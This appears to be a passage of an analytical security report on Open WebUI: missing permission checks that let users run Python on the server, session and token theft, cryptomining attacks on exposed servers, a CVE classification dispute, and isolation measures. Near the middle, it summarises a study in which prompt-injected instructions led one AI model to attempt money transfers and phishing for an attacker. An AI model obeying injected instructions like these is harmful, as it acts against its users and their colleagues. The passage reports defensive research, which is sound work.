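Until version 0.9.5, Open WebUI required `workspace.tools` or Tools Import to save a new Tool, but only a write grant to change the code of an existing one. A user with a write grant but neither permission could therefore run Python in the backend process. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45395 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers have also shown how to reach the backend process through the session of someone who has the permission, and attackers have used servers that had no login.

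### Missing checks

The advisory that GCVE reproduces, published on 14 May 2026, compares the checks on the two requests.

| Who is asking | Creating a Tool | Changing a Tool's code, before 0.9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator | Allowed | Allowed |
| A user with `workspace.tools` or Tools Import | Allowed | Refused, unless they own the Tool or have a write grant |
| The Tool's owner, without either permission | Refused | Allowed |
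| A user with only a write grant on the Tool | Refused | Allowed |

After either check, the server runs the submitted text with `exec()`. A write grant is meant for collaboration and lets a colleague edit text in a prompt or a collection of documents, but the text of a Tool is a program, so a colleague who can edit it can run code on the server.

The people who can really put code into the backend process are those who pass the check on at least one route:

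$$W = \bigcup_{r} W_r$$

Here $r$ is a route by which code can enter the process, and $W_r$ is the set of people who pass the check on that route. Access from different routes adds up, just as permissions from several groups do, so a strict check on one route can't make up for a lax check on another.

If an administrator of the invented company had given the Sales group write access to the weather Tool so that members could correct its description, all 120 of them could also have replaced its code. The number of people able to run Python in the backend process would have risen from 6 to 126, but the permissions page would still have shown `workspace.tools` as on for Tool Builders only.

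Revoking the permission did not stop users with write access to a Tool from changing its code. In the advisory's demonstration, an administrator switches `workspace.tools` off for everyone. The server then refuses to let an ordinary user create a Tool, but it accepts the same user's new code for a Tool on which they have a write grant, and runs it as root in the default container. Owners also passed the update check, so a Tool Builder who lost the permission after moving to another team could have kept rewriting their own Tools. The advisory recommends comparing the submitted code with the saved code and requiring an authoring permission if they differ.

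GitHub Security Lab (2026) found a second missing check, on the right to use tools, in version 0.6.43. The lab used an AI agent it had built to look for flaws. Two of its researchers reviewed the finding, and the lab reported it to the maintainers on 5 January 2026.

In the programming interface for chats, the server never checked whether the user was allowed to use the requested tools. The callable set was then simply the list in the request:

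$$C(u,r) = R(r)$$

Making a tool private didn't block requests that named it, and the server made the call with its own stored credentials. If the company had connected a private MCP server with a token for its code repositories, a salesperson could have supplied that server's identifier and had the model read the repositories. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the platform didn't check whether the salesperson was allowed to use the tool.

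The flaw didn't let anyone write a Tool, so it led to code execution only where a restricted tool accepted code, such as a shell tool that an administrator had reserved for the engineers.

The maintainers fixed it in two steps. According to Corgea, version 0.7.0 added the check for Tools stored in Open WebUI, but requests for MCP servers that an administrator had connected went through separate code, which had no check until version 0.8.6. The lab had demonstrated the flaw with an MCP server, so its demonstration still worked after the first fix. The lab published its advisory in May, after both releases.

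In a third case, any signed-in user could still run Python after an administrator had turned code execution off. OSV's *GHSA-482j-2pq6-q5w4* (2026) describes the flaw, which affected instances that used a Jupyter server to run Python. The settings showed code execution as off, but the part of the server that forwarded code to Jupyter never checked that setting. The person who reported the flaw confirmed it on version 0.8.11 in March 2026.

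The code ran in Jupyter's container, separate from the backend process. That container could reach other services on the internal network, and the reporter used it to read a secret from a test service that outsiders couldn't reach. In version 0.8.12, the server checks the setting before it forwards any code. The same change closed a similar gap in the platform's document search.

The Jupyter flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, while the flaw in updating Tools has a score of 7.2 in OSV. The scores differ only because of the privileges an attacker needs, which are rated "low" for the Jupyter flaw and "high" for the Tool flaw. Those ratings are defensible, since any signed-in user could exploit the Jupyter flaw, but only people with a write grant could exploit the Tool flaw. An administrator might still fix the Tool flaw first, because it gave direct access to everybody's chats and the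 platform's keys.

A similar flaw exposed Tools' source code to people with only a read grant until the maintainers fixed it in version 0.11.0. According to OSV, exporting a Tool's source required a separate permission, while three other requests returned the source without it. The developers had defined a reply format that left the source out, but a second format built on it allowed extra fields, and the source was returned as one of them.

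### Borrowed identities

Even a correct permission check depends on the server identifying who sent the request. An attacker who can act through a Tool Builder's session will pass the check, because the server attributes the attacker's requests to the Tool Builder.

Simonovich (2026), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-64496, in Direct Connections, a feature that lets users connect to an outside model server of their choice. The feature is off by default (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-1729*). A model server normally sends back text for the browser to display. Open WebUI's web page also accepted a special kind of message that contained JavaScript, and ran the script without checking whether the message came from the platform or the outside server.

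A script running in the page can read the page's stored data, including the token that identifies the signed-in user. A hostile server could therefore copy the token as soon as a user sent it a first message. Anyone with the token could act as that user, and Simonovich adds that these tokens last a long time by default.

How much damage followed depended on the victim's permissions. Simonovich imagines two victims who make the same mistake:

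- An ordinary user connects to a model server that a colleague has recommended. The attacker gets months of chats, the uploaded documents and any passwords pasted into a conversation. The server itself remains secure, because the account has no way to run code on it.
- A data analyst with `workspace.tools` connects to a free model that someone has shared in an online community. The attacker uses the stolen token to create a Tool, and its code runs in the backend process. The attacker now has everybody's chats and a way into the internal network.

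In the invented company, six of the 202 accounts would give an attacker control of the server. If ten people chosen at random fell for the trick, the chance that at least one was among the six would be about 27%. After the accident with the Staff group, a single victim would be enough. The true figure for a well-run company is probably higher than 27%, because people who try out unfamiliar model servers are also likely to write Tools.

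Simonovich reported the flaw on 8 October 2025. The maintainers' first patch, on 19 October, was incomplete, but version 0.6.35 blocks such messages when they come through Direct Connections. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against attacks like this one, and does not report that anybody used the flaw against a real organisation. The contrast between the two victims holds regardless, because it follows from what each account was allowed to do.

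A later flaw let people use another user's session without stealing a token. It came from the default Code Interpreter, which runs Python in the user's own browser. The server uses a session number to send the code to the right browser. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3592* (2026) explains that the server took this number from the user's request and checked that the session was connected, but not that it belonged to the person making the request.

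A user who knew a colleague's session number could run Python or a tool in the colleague's browser, with the colleague's identity. Anyone who could read a shared note received the session numbers of everyone else who had it open. If the colleague was an administrator, the code could use their session to create a Function, which then ran in the backend process. The administrator only had to open a note from an ordinary user while the Code Interpreter was enabled.

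The catalogue entry for this flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-59216* (2026), is dated 9 July 2026 and gives it a severity of 7.7. Version 0.10.0 compares the session's owner with the signed-in user, which blocks even an attacker who already knows the number. If the maintainers had only made the numbers harder to find, anyone who learned one in some other way could still have used it.

Running the Code Interpreter in the browser therefore protects the server only as well as the platform checks what reaches an administrator's browser. For the same reason, administrators are safer using a second, ordinary account for everyday chats.

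### Servers without a login

Open WebUI requires people to sign in by default. An operator can turn this off, for instance on a laptop with a single user, but doing so is dangerous if the server is reachable from the internet.

Hernandez and Rizzo (2025), in *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload*, describe an attack on a customer of their employer, the security company Sysdig. The customer had a training system running Open WebUI and had accidentally exposed it to the internet. The system had no login and gave every visitor administrator privileges. Attackers found it and added a Tool, probably with an automated script. They built the Tool from one of Open WebUI's own templates, adding their program at the end.

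The program ran when the server loaded the Tool, without any model calling it. It installed two cryptocurrency miners, hid them from the list of running processes, set itself to restart whenever the machine did, and reported to the attackers through the chat service Discord. Its Windows version also stole passwords and other credentials. Sysdig's monitoring detected the attack.

One of the attackers' two wallets contained about $700, and the balance of the other is unknown. Hernandez and Rizzo don't report that anyone read the chats or copied the platform's keys, although the same access would have allowed both. The attackers seem to have wanted the processor more than the data. That may have been lucky for the customer, because mining software uses a lot of computing power and connects to known addresses, so it is easier to notice than someone copying a database.

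This attack was probably part of a longer campaign. The security news site Cybernews described a series of attacks on Open WebUI servers in an analysis that ThreatCluster's *OpenWebUI*, an index of security reports, dates to 19 March 2026. SC Media's *OpenWebUI servers targeted for extensive cryptomining* says the campaign began in late 2024. The programs mined cryptocurrency, stole credentials and reported through Discord. Early versions loaded a Java component, as the program in Sysdig's case did. Cybernews traced 14 versions to the same source.

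According to Compare the Cloud's *Open-Source AI Servers Hijacked with Cryptominers and Infostealers for Over a Year*, the researchers found 98 Open WebUI servers with no login. Attackers had compromised 45 of them (46%). Another 33 had configuration conflicts and system errors, and 11 worked normally and showed no signs of an intrusion. The published figures don't account for the other nine. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* says the 33 showed signs of compromise, but the article itself mentions only conflicts and errors.

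SC Media attributes the attacks to CVE-2025-63391, a flaw that supposedly affected nearly all Open WebUI servers online. Open WebUI's *CVE-2025-63391* (2026) documents that the record's issuer has since withdrawn it as not a security issue. The attackers wouldn't have needed the flaw, because adding a Tool is an ordinary use of the platform on a server that requires no login and gives everyone administrator privileges.

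The researchers also counted more than 2,000 servers on which anyone could register an account. A stranger can run code on such a server immediately if new accounts become administrators, or if nobody has registered yet, because the first account becomes an administrator. Cybernews doesn't say how many of the 2,000 met either condition.

Other counts help show how common such mistakes are. Hernandez and Rizzo found more than 17,000 Open WebUI servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but couldn't tell how many were badly configured. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a test by Wiz of LiteLLM gateways. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a wider search by researchers at Mysterium VPN.

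| Reported | Counted by | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sysdig | Open WebUI servers listed on Shodan | Over 17,000 |
| March 2026 | Cybernews | Open WebUI servers online | About 12,000 |
| March 2026 | Cybernews | Those open to registration by anyone | Over 2,000 |
| March 2026 | Cybernews | Those with no login | 98 |
| September 2026 | Wiz | LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet | 3,074 |
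| September 2026 | Wiz | Those that accepted the example administrator key | 294 |
| September 2026 | Mysterium VPN | AI endpoints of all kinds exposed to the internet | 36,769 |

The two groups probably searched in different ways, so the first two rows don't show that Open WebUI became less popular. By Cybernews's count, about 0.8% of the Open WebUI servers online had no login, while 9.6% of LiteLLM gateways accepted a key anyone could look up. A plausible reason is that Open WebUI requires a login unless someone changes a setting, whereas a LiteLLM operator who copies an example has to remember to replace the key.

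Paganini adds that only 2% of the 36,769 endpoints had an "HTTP authentication gate". This figure could understate how many require a password, because some programs, such as Open WebUI, have their own login page, which a scan might miss if it checks only for a gate in front of the program.

Open WebUI's security policy covers only servers whose security settings are at their defaults or stricter, which excludes a server without a login. This is a reasonable way to judge reports of flaws, but it doesn't help an operator who turned the login off for a test and forgot about it. On that server, the administrator's settings for `workspace.tools` no longer have any effect.

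### The same check on every route

In CVE-2026-45395, Open WebUI's code for updating Tools reached the same `exec()` as its code for creating them, but without the same permission check. This broke another of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority may have changed since. An advisory in GitLab's database describes such a case in Open WebUI. The server looks up the user's role in the database for each ordinary web request, but for the live connection that a browser keeps open, it looked the role up once and remembered it. A demoted administrator therefore kept administrator rights on that connection until it closed. Open WebUI accepts Tools and Functions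 through ordinary web requests, so this flaw alone didn't let a former administrator load code.

Checking every route is hard partly because developers keep adding new ones. Version 0.13.0, for example, added a feature that lets a model create a Tool during a chat. This added another set to the union $W$, and the developers had to give the feature the same check as the editor. A safer design sends every request through a single check, which then covers new features automatically.

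In *Metis*, Yu (2026) describes a runtime for coding agents, which is the software that receives a model's tool calls and carries them out. The runtime, also called Metis, keeps its built-in tools, plugins and MCP servers in one registry and sends every call through one permission gate. Yu argues that coverage is the central question for such a gate, because an agent can often produce the same effect in several ways. For example, a rule that stops the file-writing tool from changing a file might not stop a shell command from changing it.

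Yu tested this on five routes: a built-in tool for writing files, the shell, an alias (a second name for a tool), an MCP server, and an MCP server loaded by a plugin. For each route, Yu wrote one change that the gate should allow and one that it should refuse. The gate handled all ten correctly.

The test checked whether the gate decided correctly on each route but never carried out the calls, so it could not show that the runtime always consults the gate. A test of this kind would have missed the Jupyter flaw, in which the setting was correct but the server never read it.

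Yu did carry out the action in a smaller experiment with a child agent, which the main agent starts to do part of a task. With the gate and a shortened list of tools in place, the runtime blocked an unauthorised action, and the child could see none of five tools that might have helped it bypass the restriction. When Yu removed both protections, the action succeeded and all five tools appeared. Yu tested only one case and removed both protections together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

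Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, measured effects more thoroughly, recording what the system actually read, wrote or sent as a script attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate tasks. The violations included using someone else's reference to a document and getting approval for an action the user had no right to perform. Liu compared two systems that apply the same checks. One, called HCP, keeps everything in a central runtime, and the other divides the checks between a gateway and the service behind it. Liu also tested a bare connection and a set of common safeguards that included scans of tool descriptions, an ownership check and approval prompts.

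| Controls | Violations that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare connection | 18 | 25 |
| Common safeguards, with every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
| Common safeguards, with every prompt declined | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 | 25 |

(With every prompt declined, one further trial was inconclusive.) The last two rows suggest that having all the checks matters more than where they are. Liu wrote both systems and the benchmark, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Liu also removed the checks from HCP one at a time, and those results are more informative.

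Removing the check that a user has a matching grant let six of the 18 attempted violations succeed. Another check ensures that a tool opens only the document the user has permission for. Removing that one let none of the 18 through, but a separate test aimed at it then produced an unauthorised read. An organisation could therefore see every attack in a fair-sized test set fail and still have a route with no check on it. To find theirs, Open WebUI's developers would have needed a test in which a user without `workspace.tools` tried to update a Tool.

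Liu also tested the two systems with live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Injected instructions reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, and it never tried to follow them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did try to, and without controls the attacker achieved four goals, including transferring money and sending a phishing link to a colleague. With either system in place, the controls blocked all ten calls the model made for an attacker. They also refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack, often because the agent had chosen a different date or title from the reference solution. In 13 sessions the agent failed a task it had completed without the controls.

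Even these systems don't cover every route, and Liu doesn't claim that they do. Both blocked direct transfers of a private note to a destination that didn't accept private data. But a user who could read the note and write to that destination could copy the text there as an ordinary argument, because the checks applied to the reference to the note and nothing marked the text as private once it was in the conversation.

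Liu also assumes that no malicious code is running inside the runtime's own process, where it could bypass the gate. Every Open WebUI Tool runs inside the backend's own process, so complete mediation can control who loads code there but not what that code does.

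## The dispute over whether tool code execution is a vulnerability

CVE-2026-45395 was a vulnerability because the server ran code from people who had no permission to write it. In October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had reported that Open WebUI runs Python supplied by its users, even when they do have permission. ZDI considered this a vulnerability, but the maintainers considered it the purpose of the feature. The dispute lasted almost eleven months, though they never disagreed about what the software does.

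### Two reports and their withdrawal

The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lets approved organisations, including ZDI, issue entries. ZDI researchers Peter Girnus and Brandon Niemczyk had found both issues, so ZDI reported them and also decided whether they deserved an entry.

CVE-2026-0766 concerns how the server passes a Tool's text to `exec()`. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Open WebUI load_tool_module_by_id Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the server doesn't properly validate the text before executing it. CVE-2026-0765 is a similar complaint about the packages that a Tool can list for the server to install.

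ZDI sent both reports on 9 October 2025, and the Open WebUI maintainers closed them the next day. ZDI asked for the reason on 15 October and for a fix on 10 November, and its timeline lists no reply. On 9 January 2026 it published both advisories as "0-days", a term for flaws that become public before a fix exists. The catalogue entries followed on 23 January. The maintainers stand by closing the reports but now say that giving no written explanation was a mistake.

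The maintainers filed a formal dispute on 4 May, heard nothing from ZDI or the CVE Program, and tried twice more. By their account, ZDI accepted their analysis of CVE-2026-0766 on 8 July but took another 56 days and several reminders to change the record. On 2 September ZDI withdrew both entries, along with a third on a different subject, which Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0767* (2026) documents.

Both entries are now marked "rejected". The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-0765* (2026) attributes the rejection to an investigation by Open WebUI that found the behaviour to be intended, and the updates to ZDI's advisories begin with "The vendor states". Neither text gives ZDI's own reasons for changing its mind, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that an independent expert found the maintainers' argument convincing.

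### The maintainers' case

Open WebUI's security policy defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in which the system behaves in an unintended way. The weakness must also affect someone other than the person reporting it and cross at least one of five security boundaries: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity and non-repudiation (being able to prove who did something).

A Tool that reads colleagues' chats clearly crosses the confidentiality boundary and affects other people, so the boundary rule alone doesn't exclude ZDI's reports. The maintainers' case depends on the word "unintended", and two other rules in the policy explain what they intend. Under one, Tools and Functions execute code by design. Under the other, unsafe actions by administrators are out of scope, including granting `workspace.tools` to someone untrustworthy.

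This is a good argument. The server does what a Tool's author asked it to do, as a Jupyter notebook would, and ordinary users can write Tools only if an administrator lets them. It is also hard to imagine a fix for CVE-2026-0766 that would leave the feature working, because the report describes what the feature is meant to do.

ZDI's complaint about validation makes slightly more sense for CVE-2026-0765, because a package list, unlike a program, has an expected form, and the server could reject entries that don't fit it. Such a check would improve the code but wouldn't protect the server from a Tool's author, who can put any command in the Python below the list. It would matter if someone could edit only the list, but Open WebUI has no such permission.

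### Why the score was 8.8

The entries had a severity of 8.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a set of questions into a number. The answers in OSV's *CVE-2026-0765* (2026) describe an attack over the network that is easy to carry out, needs no help from a victim, and does the maximum damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The remaining question is what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. With the other answers fixed, the CVSS formula reduces to

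$$\text{score} = 5.87 + 4.57\,p$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The 5.87 measures the damage, and $p$ is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 if they need low privileges and 0.27 if they need high ones. The three possible scores are 9.8, 8.8 and 7.2.

ZDI rated the privileges required as "low", which implies that any signed-in user could carry out the attack. The maintainers say the rating should be "high" because only administrators and users with the "root-equivalent" `workspace.tools` permission can reach the code. That would give a score of 7.2, the same as in the advisory for CVE-2026-45395. The severity label wouldn't have changed, since CVSS calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High".

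The maintainers are right about the privileges, but their argument justifies more than a lower score. If a tool author already has all the access that a shell on the server would give, running code adds nothing, so the damage term should be zero. Version 3.1 of the CVSS specification tells scorers to count only the increase in access that an attacker gains (ZDI used version 3.0). A score of 7.2 would therefore be an odd compromise, because code execution is either a large gain over a modest permission or no gain over one equivalent to a shell. The maintainers take the second view and mention 7.2 only in case somebody insists on a number.

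### Warnings and labels

The strongest argument against the maintainers is that administrators may not understand what they are granting, which ZDI's advisories don't discuss. The developers may have intended tools to execute code, but an administrator who switches on Tools Access may mean to grant much less.

In February 2026 the permissions page in Open WebUI's documentation described Tools Access as access to "the Tools workspace to manage functions/tools". The entry carried no warning and sat in a long list with permissions for importing prompts, deleting chats and using text-to-speech. The page advised administrators to keep sensitive features out of the defaults and to grant advanced ones through groups with names like "Power Users", but its examples of advanced features were image generation and file uploads. It did single out a permission for extra care elsewhere, in a special note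 on API keys.

On a later overview page, Open WebUI calls permissions "granular feature flags" and gives deleting chats and searching the web as examples. Someone who read only these two pages could reasonably have grouped tool authoring with image generation. To learn that tool authoring amounts to shell access, they would also have had to read the security documentation.

These pages are documentation, not the settings screen, and nobody seems to have counted how many administrators have misunderstood the permission. Still, the maintainers' argument depends on the administrator having made an informed decision, which a short warning beside the switch would have made more likely.

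Other features of the platform make a mistake here more damaging. Nobody reviews community plugins for security, and in the default container their code runs as root. Permission checks have also failed repeatedly. Besides CVE-2026-45395, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45350* lists the flaw that let users call restricted tools until version 0.8.6. Because plugin code runs without a sandbox, a missing check can expose the whole server, whereas on another platform it might have exposed one document.

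That is a good reason to change the design, but it doesn't make an authorised author's code a vulnerability.

### Where the May 2026 advisory drew the line

On 14 May 2026, ten days after filing their dispute, the maintainers published the advisory for CVE-2026-45395. The text reproduced in GitLab's advisory database explicitly accepts that `exec()` runs without a sandbox and identifies only the missing permission check as a flaw. It also quotes the security policy's comparison with shell access in support of the report, since a way around a permission as powerful as a shell must be serious.

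The previous section used $W$ for the set of people who can actually put code into the backend process. Let $H$ be the people who hold a permission to do so, including administrators, and $T$ the people whom the organisation would trust with a shell on the server. Two things can go wrong:

$$W \setminus H \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad H \setminus T \neq \varnothing$$

The expression on the left means that somebody can run code without having the permission, which the maintainers treat as a vulnerability. The one on the right means that somebody has the permission who shouldn't, which they treat as a misconfiguration. The accident with the Staff group at the invented company was a misconfiguration that raised $H$ from 6 people to 202 while $T$ stayed at 6, so 196 people could take over the server although the software had worked correctly. An attacker who stole one of their passwords could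 do the same, whether a vulnerability or a misconfiguration had given them that access.

The maintainers have applied this distinction more generously than their policy suggests. Under its current wording, they close reports of "any attack chain through Tools or Functions" as intended behaviour. Read literally, that would exclude CVE-2026-45395 and a flaw described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-59214*, which the maintainers fixed in version 0.10.0. In the second case, when somebody clicked Run on Python code in a chat, the code ran in their browser as part of Open WebUI's own page, so it could send requests with their login. If an administrator clicked, the code could then run on the server through a tool. The maintainers accepted the report even though the attack ended in tool code, presumably because the attacker had no permission to put code there. The rule would be clearer if it stated this exception.

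### PostgreSQL's answer in 2019

The developers of the database PostgreSQL had a very similar argument seven years earlier. The security company Trustwave published a blog post about `COPY ... PROGRAM`, a command that lets superusers and members of the `pg_execute_server_program` role run programs on the server. The CVE catalogue listed it as CVE-2019-9193. Hagander writes in *When a vulnerability is not a vulnerability* that Trustwave had warned the project's security team in advance, and that the team had replied that the feature was working as intended.

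The project responded publicly three days after the entry appeared. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) explains that "there exists no security boundary" between a superuser and the operating-system account that runs the server, which is why the server will not run as root. On the project's mailing list, the developer Tom Lane (2019) added that if PostgreSQL were trying to maintain such a boundary, it could hardly offer its "untrusted" programming languages, which let superusers write unrestricted code inside the database.

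In a later exchange between Lane and Katz (2019), *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM*, Lane wasn't sure that the PostgreSQL project had spelled out its security model anywhere. Hagander agreed that new users needed better documentation and wrote that, although PostgreSQL had no vulnerability, "a non-trivial number of installations" did, because they gave superuser rights to people who shouldn't have them.

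A commenter on Hagander's post objected that documenting a security hole doesn't close it. She gave the example of Windows Metafile, an image format that could contain code for Windows to run. Microsoft patched this feature even though it was documented and worked as designed. Hagander replied that nobody removes the root account from Linux just because it is dangerous.

The important difference between these examples is consent. People who opened a Windows Metafile image thought they were looking at a picture and had not agreed to run a program. Whoever logs in as root knows what the account can do. An administrator who grants Tools Access has agreed to give a user more power, but may not know how much the permission allows.

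PostgreSQL has the better design on this point. An administrator can see from the name `pg_execute_server_program` that members of the role can execute programs on the server, whereas the name "Tools Access" does not make clear what it permits.

ZDI withdrew its entries, but CVE-2019-9193 is still in the catalogue, where GCVE (2019) lists it as published and tagged "Disputed". Companies that rely on the catalogue have had to judge the entry for themselves. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) marks the distribution's packages as not affected, while INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) gives the entry a score of 7.2.

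In *BUG #15731*, Rajwade, a PostgreSQL user, asked for help after a Sonatype scanner rated the entry 9.8. The CVSS formula above gives that score to an attack that needs no account. The description Rajwade quoted also named the wrong role, `pg_read_server_files`, whose members can't use the command.

### What the classification changes for operators

People who run Open WebUI have to respond differently to a vulnerability than to intended behaviour, even when both let someone else execute Python on the server.

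| What happened | How the maintainers classify it | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A Tool Builder's Tool reads colleagues' chats | Intended behaviour | Decide again who should write Tools |
| An administrator gives all staff Tools Access by accident | Misconfiguration | Switch the permission off |
| An administrator installs a malicious plugin | Unsafe action by an administrator | Review code before saving it |
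| A user with only a write grant replaces a Tool's code | Vulnerability | Update to version 0.9.5 or later |
| Code in a chat uses an administrator's login | Vulnerability | Update to version 0.10.0 or later |

No update will fix the first three problems. Before the withdrawal, Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting open-webui package, versions [0,0.8.11)* (2026) recommended upgrading to version 0.8.11 to address CVE-2026-0765. Operators who followed this advice might have thought the problem was solved, but Tools can still make the server install packages unless someone turns that feature off.

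Scanners that compare version numbers with the catalogue can also give false reassurance, since they would report nothing about an up-to-date server on which 202 people can write Tools. Rejecting the two entries was correct, but it removed one of the few ways an operator might have learned about the risk without reading the documentation.

In a mailing-list discussion of disputed CVEs archived by Openwall (2025), one participant suggested a lower-level identifier that could raise awareness of such cases without treating them as ordinary vulnerabilities. Another expected disagreements to continue, partly because some vendors dispute entries "just to protect their brand". Open WebUI's maintainers benefit from a short list of vulnerabilities, and they claim the right to decide what belongs on it. But they also published 19 advisories about their own software in two days in September 2026, which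 is evidence against a policy of hiding flaws.

Withdrawn entries can keep producing alerts for a long time. On 30 October 2026 the maintainers looked up all 26 rejected entries about their software in several other databases. According to Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* (2026), Positive Technologies still showed all 26 as active, Vulmon showed 20 and SentinelOne showed 9, while Rapid7 had marked them all as rejected. Open WebUI also documents a case in which the Vulners database displayed a machine-generated score for an entry seven weeks after its issuer had withdrawn it as a false positive. An operator who gets an alert can check the entry's status on the CVE Program's site before searching for a patch.

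Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning people about vulnerable software, has missed real vulnerabilities. After the maintainers published their 19 advisories, another issuer, VulnCheck, created its own catalogue entries for them before GitHub had assigned numbers. The copies in GitHub's database didn't list the affected package or versions, so Dependabot has never sent an alert based on any of them.

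The maintainers now wait for GitHub to assign a number before they publish an advisory. This should make alerts more accurate, but they will arrive about four weeks or longer after the fixed version comes out. Open WebUI's code is public, so during those weeks anyone can find the flaw by comparing the fixed version with the previous one. The maintainers have already seen people use automated tools to monitor their changes, hoping to file reports. An operator who updates only after an alert could be exposed to an attack for a month.

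## Ways to limit what tool code can reach

Updating Open WebUI adds missing checks, but it doesn't limit what an authorised Tool's code can do. An operator can limit that only by letting fewer people add code or by running the code somewhere with less access.

How well each measure works depends partly on who wrote the malicious code. A colleague with `workspace.tools` can use their own account to read whatever the Tool returns, but a stranger whose plugin an administrator has imported has no account and needs another way to get stolen data out of the network.

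### Fewer plugins and fewer authors

Setting `ENABLE_PLUGINS` to false is the strictest limit, because the server then runs no Tools or Functions. A stolen Tool Builder password then gives an attacker no more access than any other user's password. The setting covers only plugins, so the operator has to secure separately any Jupyter server or Open Terminal container that accepts code. It also doesn't undo changes that earlier Tools made to the database.

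The company would also lose useful plugins, including protective ones such as Filters that replace customers' names before text reaches a hosted model. But it may need fewer plugins than it has. Open WebUI suggests first checking whether the platform already does the job, and notes that plugins that duplicate built-in features still rank near the top of its library.

A milder step is to stop Tools from installing Python packages when they load. Open WebUI recommends building the packages into the container image instead, which gives someone a chance to examine them first. This protects the server from a bad package that an author lists in good faith, but not from a malicious author.

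Organisations that keep plugins can let fewer people write them. If the invented company gave its four Tool Builders' work to the two administrators, the number of accounts that could take over the server would fall from six to two. If a phishing attack compromised ten accounts at random, the chance that at least one of them could run code on the server would fall from about 27% to about 10%. Either administrator could still do everything a Tool Builder can do now.

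### Less access for the whole server

n8n's *Harden task runners* lists ways to restrict the processes in which that workflow program runs its users' code. Operators can run them under `nobody`, an account with almost no rights, and make the container's file system read-only apart from a small temporary folder. They can use a "distroless" image, which leaves out the shell and the package manager. They can also add a rule for AppArmor, a Linux security feature, that stops code from reading environment variables through the system's process files.

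These are sensible precautions for a container that holds only users' code. They would achieve much less on Open WebUI's own container, even if the platform ran well under them:

- As explained earlier, a Tool's author can become an administrator even from a non-root account and without a shell program.
- A read-only file system would stop the author from altering the platform's program files, as the RAGFlow intruders did. But the database has to stay writable, and it holds the Tools that the server loads again after a restart.
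- The AppArmor rule comes too late, because the platform has already read its settings into memory that the Tool shares.

Limits on processor time and memory have a similar weakness. Open WebUI's instructions for Open Terminal cap the container at two processors and 2 GB of memory. Docker slows a program that exceeds the processor limit and kills one that exceeds the memory limit. The same caps on the chat server would limit how much of the machine a cryptocurrency miner could use, but a Tool that used up the allowed memory could bring down the platform for everybody.

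Limiting outgoing connections is more effective. Open WebUI describes two ways to do this for Open Terminal. In one, the terminal has no internet access and is on a private network that only the chat server can reach. In the other, a firewall inside the container lets it connect only to listed domains, such as those of GitHub and the Python package index. The container needs an extra privilege to set up this firewall, which it then permanently drops. If it can't drop the privilege, it shuts down.

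Suppose the company put a similar limit on its chat server and let it connect only to its model provider and the weather service. An imported plugin could not send the platform's keys to its author's own server, but a Tool Builder could still have a Tool print them in the chat. The company would also need to choose the permitted sites carefully, because some sites accept uploads from anybody. For example, code that can reach GitHub can send stolen data to an account there.

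### A separate place for the code

A stronger measure is to run user-written code outside the platform's process, though the protection depends heavily on how separate the code is. n8n runs such code in a task runner, which has two modes. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes internal mode, in which the task runner shares n8n's account, as "insecure by design". In external mode, the task runner has its own container, often called a *sidecar*. The developers recommend external mode for production and have deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, but internal mode is still the default.

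*My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that an MCP server on somebody's own computer typically runs with that person's file permissions. The approval prompt doesn't restrict which files the server can open. Running tool code in a separate process keeps it out of the platform's memory, but code that runs under the same account as the platform can still open the same files.

A container limits what tool code can reach only if little is put in it or shared with it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how a compromised server can escape its container by writing a script to a shared folder; the script then runs on the host. It also advises operators never to give such a container access to the Docker socket. Anything stored in the container is available to all the code running there. Open WebUI's *Environment variables* warns that everyone who shares a terminal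 can read the settings stored in it, so a password added for one person's script is available to all of them.

Open Terminal can give each user a separate Linux account inside one container. Open WebUI calls this a workspace split and recommends it only where the users trust one another equally, because creating the accounts requires elevated privileges in the container and any user could gain root access to it. Users who need protection from one another need separate containers.

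### Why filtering Python is weak

Leaving the code where it is and rejecting anything dangerous before running it would take less work. A filter might refuse programs that import Python's modules for files and processes, or that mention certain names.

The first difficulty is that harmless and harmful programs use the same modules. The weather Tool needs a library for web requests, which can also send colleagues' chats to a stranger. The second is that a program can reach a module without naming it. Python objects hold references to one another, so code can often start from an ordinary object and follow references to one that opens files. It can also assemble a name from fragments while it runs, after the filter has checked the text. An attacker needs only one such path that the filter's developers failed to block.

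n8n's developers have run into this repeatedly. Their task runners restrict what Python code may use, and researchers found at least four ways around the restrictions in 2026:

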